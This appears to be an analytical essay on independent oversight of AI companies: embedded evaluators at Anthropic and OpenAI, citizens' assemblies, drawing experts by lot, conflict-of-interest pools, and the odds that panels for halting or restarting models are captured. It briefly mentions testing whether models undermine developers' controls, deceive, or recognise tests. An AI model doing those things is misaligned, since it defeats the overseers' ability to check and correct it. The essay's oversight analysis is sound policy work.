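In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and independence, so they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

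Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

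Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. A British House of Commons committee asked why parts of METR's report were missing. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information could help other developers move faster. She declined to give it to the committee and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

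OpenAI made similar but narrower arrangements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

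*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

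Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

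Governments are also starting to mandate outside scrutiny. An Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These auditors will face the same questions about ties and access as current evaluators.

There is little reason to fear power-seekers under the present arrangements, because evaluators can't order a company to do anything and nothing suggests that people who choose this work are less honest than others. The bigger weakness is that the company under review picks its evaluators and sets their terms. Choosing evaluators by lot could stop the company from picking them, which would be worth doing even if every applicant were honest.

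### What panels of the public have done

AI companies organised most of the large public exercises on AI that Landemore describes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment on a virtual-reality platform owned by Meta, the company behind Facebook. Meta held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how chatbots should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep people's data.

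Anthropic went further in using the results. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans, then trained a model on them. In some areas the model was less biased than one that followed principles the company had written. In 2025 Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. The interviews took a week, but they reached only people who already used the company's product, and the participants could not argue with each other.

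These efforts seem to have achieved little. Anthropic rewrote the principles for its models in January 2026. Landemore complains that a small internal team did this with help from a few outside experts and the model itself, but none from the public. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public opinion on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

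The 2023 trial is good evidence that ordinary people can supply principles that developers can use. But participants in these exercises were asked what they wanted from AI, not whether a particular model was safe, so the results provide very little evidence about whether a lay panel could assess a safety argument.

Landemore now proposes a worldwide consultation in three stages. AI systems would first interview a large part of the world's population and draft a statement of what people want the technology to do and never do. Online groups would then debate the draft with AI facilitators. Finally, national and local citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one. She concedes that the first stage might not reach a representative public and that the AI systems would distort what people said. The Economist compared answers from 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that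 the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. The AI companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be running a consultation about how to limit AI companies. The later stages would reduce that conflict only if somebody else paid for them and chose the questions.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied government calls for public comment on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which received 510, 326 and 73 comments respectively. Academics wrote more than half of the Colombian comments. Aaronson and Moreno found that the governments did little to reach a broad public and did not appear responsive to the comments they received. Drawing participants by lot could broaden participation, since organisers would approach people who had never heard of the consultation. But officials could ignore a panel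 as easily as written comments, unless a law required them to respond.

Some supporters of choosing people by lot say AI governance badly needs it. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that questions about how AI should change society are political as well as technical, so company owners, experts and politicians should not settle them alone. It says it has no active project on the subject.

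### What an assembly should decide

Xiyue (2026) made a more careful version of that argument in August 2026, in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Xiyue favours assemblies for some of the work and considers them well suited to saying what a society values, how much risk it will bear for it, and whether an institution's past actions were legitimate. Xiyue would not have them diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis needs speed and specialised knowledge, and because sharing the details with a whole assembly could be dangerous. Xiyue also would not have them run the response to an emergency, though they could help to set its limits in advance. Those limits might, for instance, allow officials to cut off a model on their own authority for up to three days.

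The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 0.7% for a panel of seven and about 10% for an assembly of 100.

Xiyue's division is sensible, but values and technical facts are harder to separate than it suggests. Suppose an assembly decides that a model may give dangerous help with a weapon in no more than one attempt in 10,000. The company runs 500 tests and the model refuses every time. A model that failed in 0.6% of attempts, sixty times the limit, would still pass all 500 tests about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above the limit with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, somebody would have to judge whether the tests resembled real attacks and whether the model had recognised them as tests. An assembly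 can set the limit, but experts have to decide what counts as evidence of meeting it, and a lenient expert could make the limit largely ineffective.

The same difficulty affects reviews of past conduct. A company might promise to stop training if a model became able to design a pathogen. Before citizens can judge whether the company should have stopped, someone has to establish what the model could do. Experts could therefore publish their answers to the factual questions first, including any disagreements, and the assembly could then apply the public's standards to those answers.

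An unsigned 2023 proposal, which draws on Landemore's lectures at Yale University, goes much further. It describes a global Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA) whose legislature would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. Recruiters would visit six randomly drawn places in each country and find one person in each. The members would meet for two weeks at about seven hours a day, or about 98 hours without days off, whereas a global assembly on climate spent 68 hours together over 11 weeks. AIRA's members would spend roughly the first week learning and the second deliberating, and would need a two-thirds majority to pass rules. A new group would replace them at the next session.

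The proposal's case for 1,170 seats rests partly on the ground that a sample of 1,067 people is enough to represent the world with a 3% margin of error. That holds only if everyone in the world has the same chance of selection. Under the proposal, every country has the same number of seats so that large countries don't dominate. This is a reasonable aim, but China and India, with about a third of the world's people, would have 12 seats between them, or about 1%, so the members would not be a representative sample of the world.

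Although the proposal relies mainly on sortition, it leaves technical oversight to appointed people. A committee of 25 would check whether companies complied and punish those that didn't. The proposal's stated reasons for not choosing the members by lot are that they need expertise and that enforcement calls for efficiency more than deliberation. The assembly would confirm them by a two-thirds vote.

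Those people would also gain influence by outlasting every two-week assembly. AIRA would let companies, universities and research institutions nominate the experts who advise the assembly, so industry would have a say in what the members heard. But it would choose facilitators by lot from a pool of screened professionals, and the assembly could replace them by a simple majority. That is a useful answer to Bagg's worry about biased facilitators, although members would first have to notice the bias.

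Companies would join AIRA voluntarily, which creates another selection problem, because reckless companies would have the strongest reason to stay out and careful ones would give up little by accepting its rules. The proposal relies on customers distrusting companies that refuse. That might work for a chatbot sold to the public, but it would do little about a model that a company used only in its own laboratories.

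### How many independent experts there are

Most citizens can't assess a safety argument, so a government might draw lots among people who can, much as Basel drew its professors from candidates the university had approved. Such a draw needs a large pool, and stricter rules on ties to AI companies shrink it.

Rules against conflicts of interest could quickly shrink the pool of candidates. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 people in a country can assess the most advanced models. Excluding the 1,200 who work for AI companies leaves 800. Excluding people with company shares, consulting work or a recent job at a company removes another 300, and excluding those with a partner or close friend at one removes 200 more, leaving 300. If 40% of those agree to serve and pass a security check, the pool has 120 people.

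Suppose that five companies each need a team of six, that each term lasts a year, and that nobody can serve again for two years. Thirty people serve at any time. At the next draw, the 60 who served in the past two years are ineligible, so the government has to fill 30 posts from the other 60 people, each of whom has an even chance of selection. A company could guess many of the people who would be chosen and start being friendly to them, although it would not know which of the 30 would come to its own offices. The draw would still help, but much less than a draw from thousands.

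The strictest conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who know best how companies build their models, because they learned it by working there. Looser rules would enlarge the pool but bring back divided loyalties. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and people would have to wait before moving between companies and auditing. Organisations that lacked enough expertise alone could combine their staff.

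The real field looks small and closely connected. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several studies before its present assignment. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, which Mowshowitz treats as a point in Goodfire's favour. He also says that Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks much like a contractor's. The proposal for auditing standards by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, six of whom work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. This is not improper, since they know the work best, but some of the people proposing the standards may later have to meet them.

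More funding could increase the number of people qualified for these roles. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity. That would train many people, but some of them would owe their careers to a company they might later have to assess. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. A levy on all AI companies could pay for the same training without letting any of them choose the trainees.

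### Who certifies them, and whether they would serve

As in the Swiss and Mexican schemes, much would depend on who controlled the list of certified experts. Companies can fairly ask for some say in it, since a careless or hostile evaluator could leak secrets worth billions of dollars. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are all good reasons to reject someone, but a company that can reject people can also use that power to exclude critics.

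Suppose a government draws a panel of seven by lot from a list of twenty experts, five of whom are especially sceptical of the company. The panel will include at least one of the five about 92% of the time. If the company can first strike out five names without giving reasons, it can remove all five sceptics. A safer rule would let the company object to a name only on stated grounds and have an outside body, such as a court, decide the objection. The certifying body could publish the whole list with each person's declared ties, so that critics could also object to people who seemed too close to the company.

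Getting specialists to accept may be harder than certifying them. Somebody who serves for a year gives up a year of research or a well-paid job, and could give up far more if a rule barred them from joining an AI company afterwards. They would also have to keep secrets from colleagues and might attract attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March intruders stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others searched its systems for weak points and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and increased its spending on security. An academic drawn by lot would not have an organisation like METR to protect them, so the government would have to supply secure offices and equipment.

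Most people ignore invitations to citizens' assemblies, but there is no figure for how many AI specialists would turn down oversight posts. Their reasons for refusing would probably be different. Few would doubt that they had anything to contribute, but many would worry about their careers. Shorter assignments would ease that worry, though an assessor who left after six weeks might have only just learned how the company worked.

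Drawing organisations instead of individuals would avoid some of these difficulties. A government could accredit several evaluation groups and assign them to companies at random, with a new draw every two or three years. The groups would keep their experienced teams and security staff, and people could decide whether to join a group before anybody knew which company it would examine. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and random assignment would prevent this. With only four or five groups, however, each company would soon be assigned the same ones again.

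### One official or a panel of seven

Suppose 5% of the people in a large, screened pool would still misuse an oversight post, for money, for influence or to help a former employer. If the government draws one official, it has a 5% chance of appointing a bad one. If it draws a panel of seven, the chance of at least one bad member is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷), but the chance of a bad majority, at least four of the seven, is only about 0.02%.

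The chance of abuse therefore depends on how many members must agree before the panel can act. A few bad members can easily act on their own if that number is low, or block everyone else if it is high. The table gives the chance that a panel contains enough bad members to do each.

| Votes needed to act | Bad members could act alone | Bad members could block the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Almost never |
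| 2 | 4.4% | Almost never |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 6 | Almost never | 4.4% |
| 7 | Almost never | 30% |

A simple majority keeps both risks very low. Giving each member individual control would be far worse than having one official, because the public would then depend on all seven members being honest. The same applies to secrets. If every member can copy a model or read its security plans, one dishonest member can do the damage whatever the voting rule. Compared with a single official, a panel of seven that decides by majority would reduce the risk of a corrupt decision from 5% to 0.02%, but giving all its members the company's secrets would raise the risk of a dishonest person seeing them from 5% to 30%. The members should therefore see sensitive material only under supervision, and should have no way to take it with them.

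The low figures also depend on a large and honest pool. If people friendly to a company made up 20% of the pool, they would have a majority on 3.3% of panels. At 40% of the pool, they would have a majority on 29%. The calculation treats the members as independent, but seven people who trained in the same laboratories and share the same friends may make the same mistake even if they are all honest.

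A panel drawn from all adults without screening would usually have nobody who understood the evidence. If one adult in 10,000 could assess a safety argument, only about 0.07% of seven-person panels would include such a person. Even a group as large as AIRA, with 1,170 members, would include at least one only about 11% of the time, if specialists were equally common everywhere, and that person would have the same vote as everyone else.

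Majority voting can even make an honest but unqualified panel worse than a single member. If members make their mistakes independently, voting improves on a single member's judgement only when members are right more than half the time. If seven experts each judge a safety argument correctly 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. But if a company's presentation misleads seven laypeople so that each is right only 45% of the time, the majority will be right only about 39% of the time.

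### Matching the method to the task

The case for including citizens chosen by lot is strongest when the task is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate the chance of an accident, but their training gives them no special authority to say whether faster medical research is worth that chance. People who choose to work on AI may also be more enthusiastic or more frightened about it than the public. An assembly could hear evidence over several weekends without learning dangerous secrets. It should advise the legislature rather than bind it, because people outside the assembly are also entitled to a say. Requiring the legislature to publish a reply would at least prevent the silence that followed the companies' exercises.

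A short-lived jury could also check many commitments, such as Altman's promise of employee-like access. Jurors could compare his words with Transluce's terms, and hear Von Arx's complaint about internal messages and OpenAI's answer that standards don't yet exist and that access will deepen. They would need no training in computer science to decide whether the company had done what it said. The jury would need a law that made such promises binding, and a body with the power to demand company records. If a commitment depends on what a model can do, as the promise about pathogens does, a panel of experts should settle that point first.

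The government should hire most assessors of test results and safety arguments in the ordinary way and use the lot for narrower purposes. People get better at this work over years of doing it, and a good examination or trial project gives better evidence of skill than a draw. The government could assign teams to companies at random, so that no company chose its own examiners. It could also draw seven certified experts to settle a dispute about whether a safety argument held up, by majority vote and with published reasons. More specialists could spare the few weeks such a dispute might last than could spend a year inside a company. If the independent pool turned out to contain only a few dozen people, the same few would serve repeatedly, and careful appointment with full disclosure of ties would work about as well.

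Choosing by lot is least suited to controlling access and emergency shutdowns. These jobs need someone on duty at all hours who knows the company's systems. If a panel of seven needed four votes to halt a model, and each member had a 60% chance of answering within ten minutes, too few would answer in time in nearly 30% of emergencies. Trained officials should hold these posts, and opening access to the most sensitive systems should require two of them. If each official had an independent 5% chance of being bad, the chance that both were bad would be only 0.25%.

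Halting a system needs a different rule from granting access to one, because an unnecessary halt is usually easier to reverse than a disaster. One official on duty could have the power to stop a model for up to three days, within limits that a citizens' assembly had discussed beforehand. Even a short halt could do harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model, so the limits would have to include a list of services the company must keep running. Restarting the model would be less urgent, so seven certified experts drawn by lot for the purpose could decide by majority vote. A bad official could then cause three days of disruption, but could not put a dangerous system back into use.
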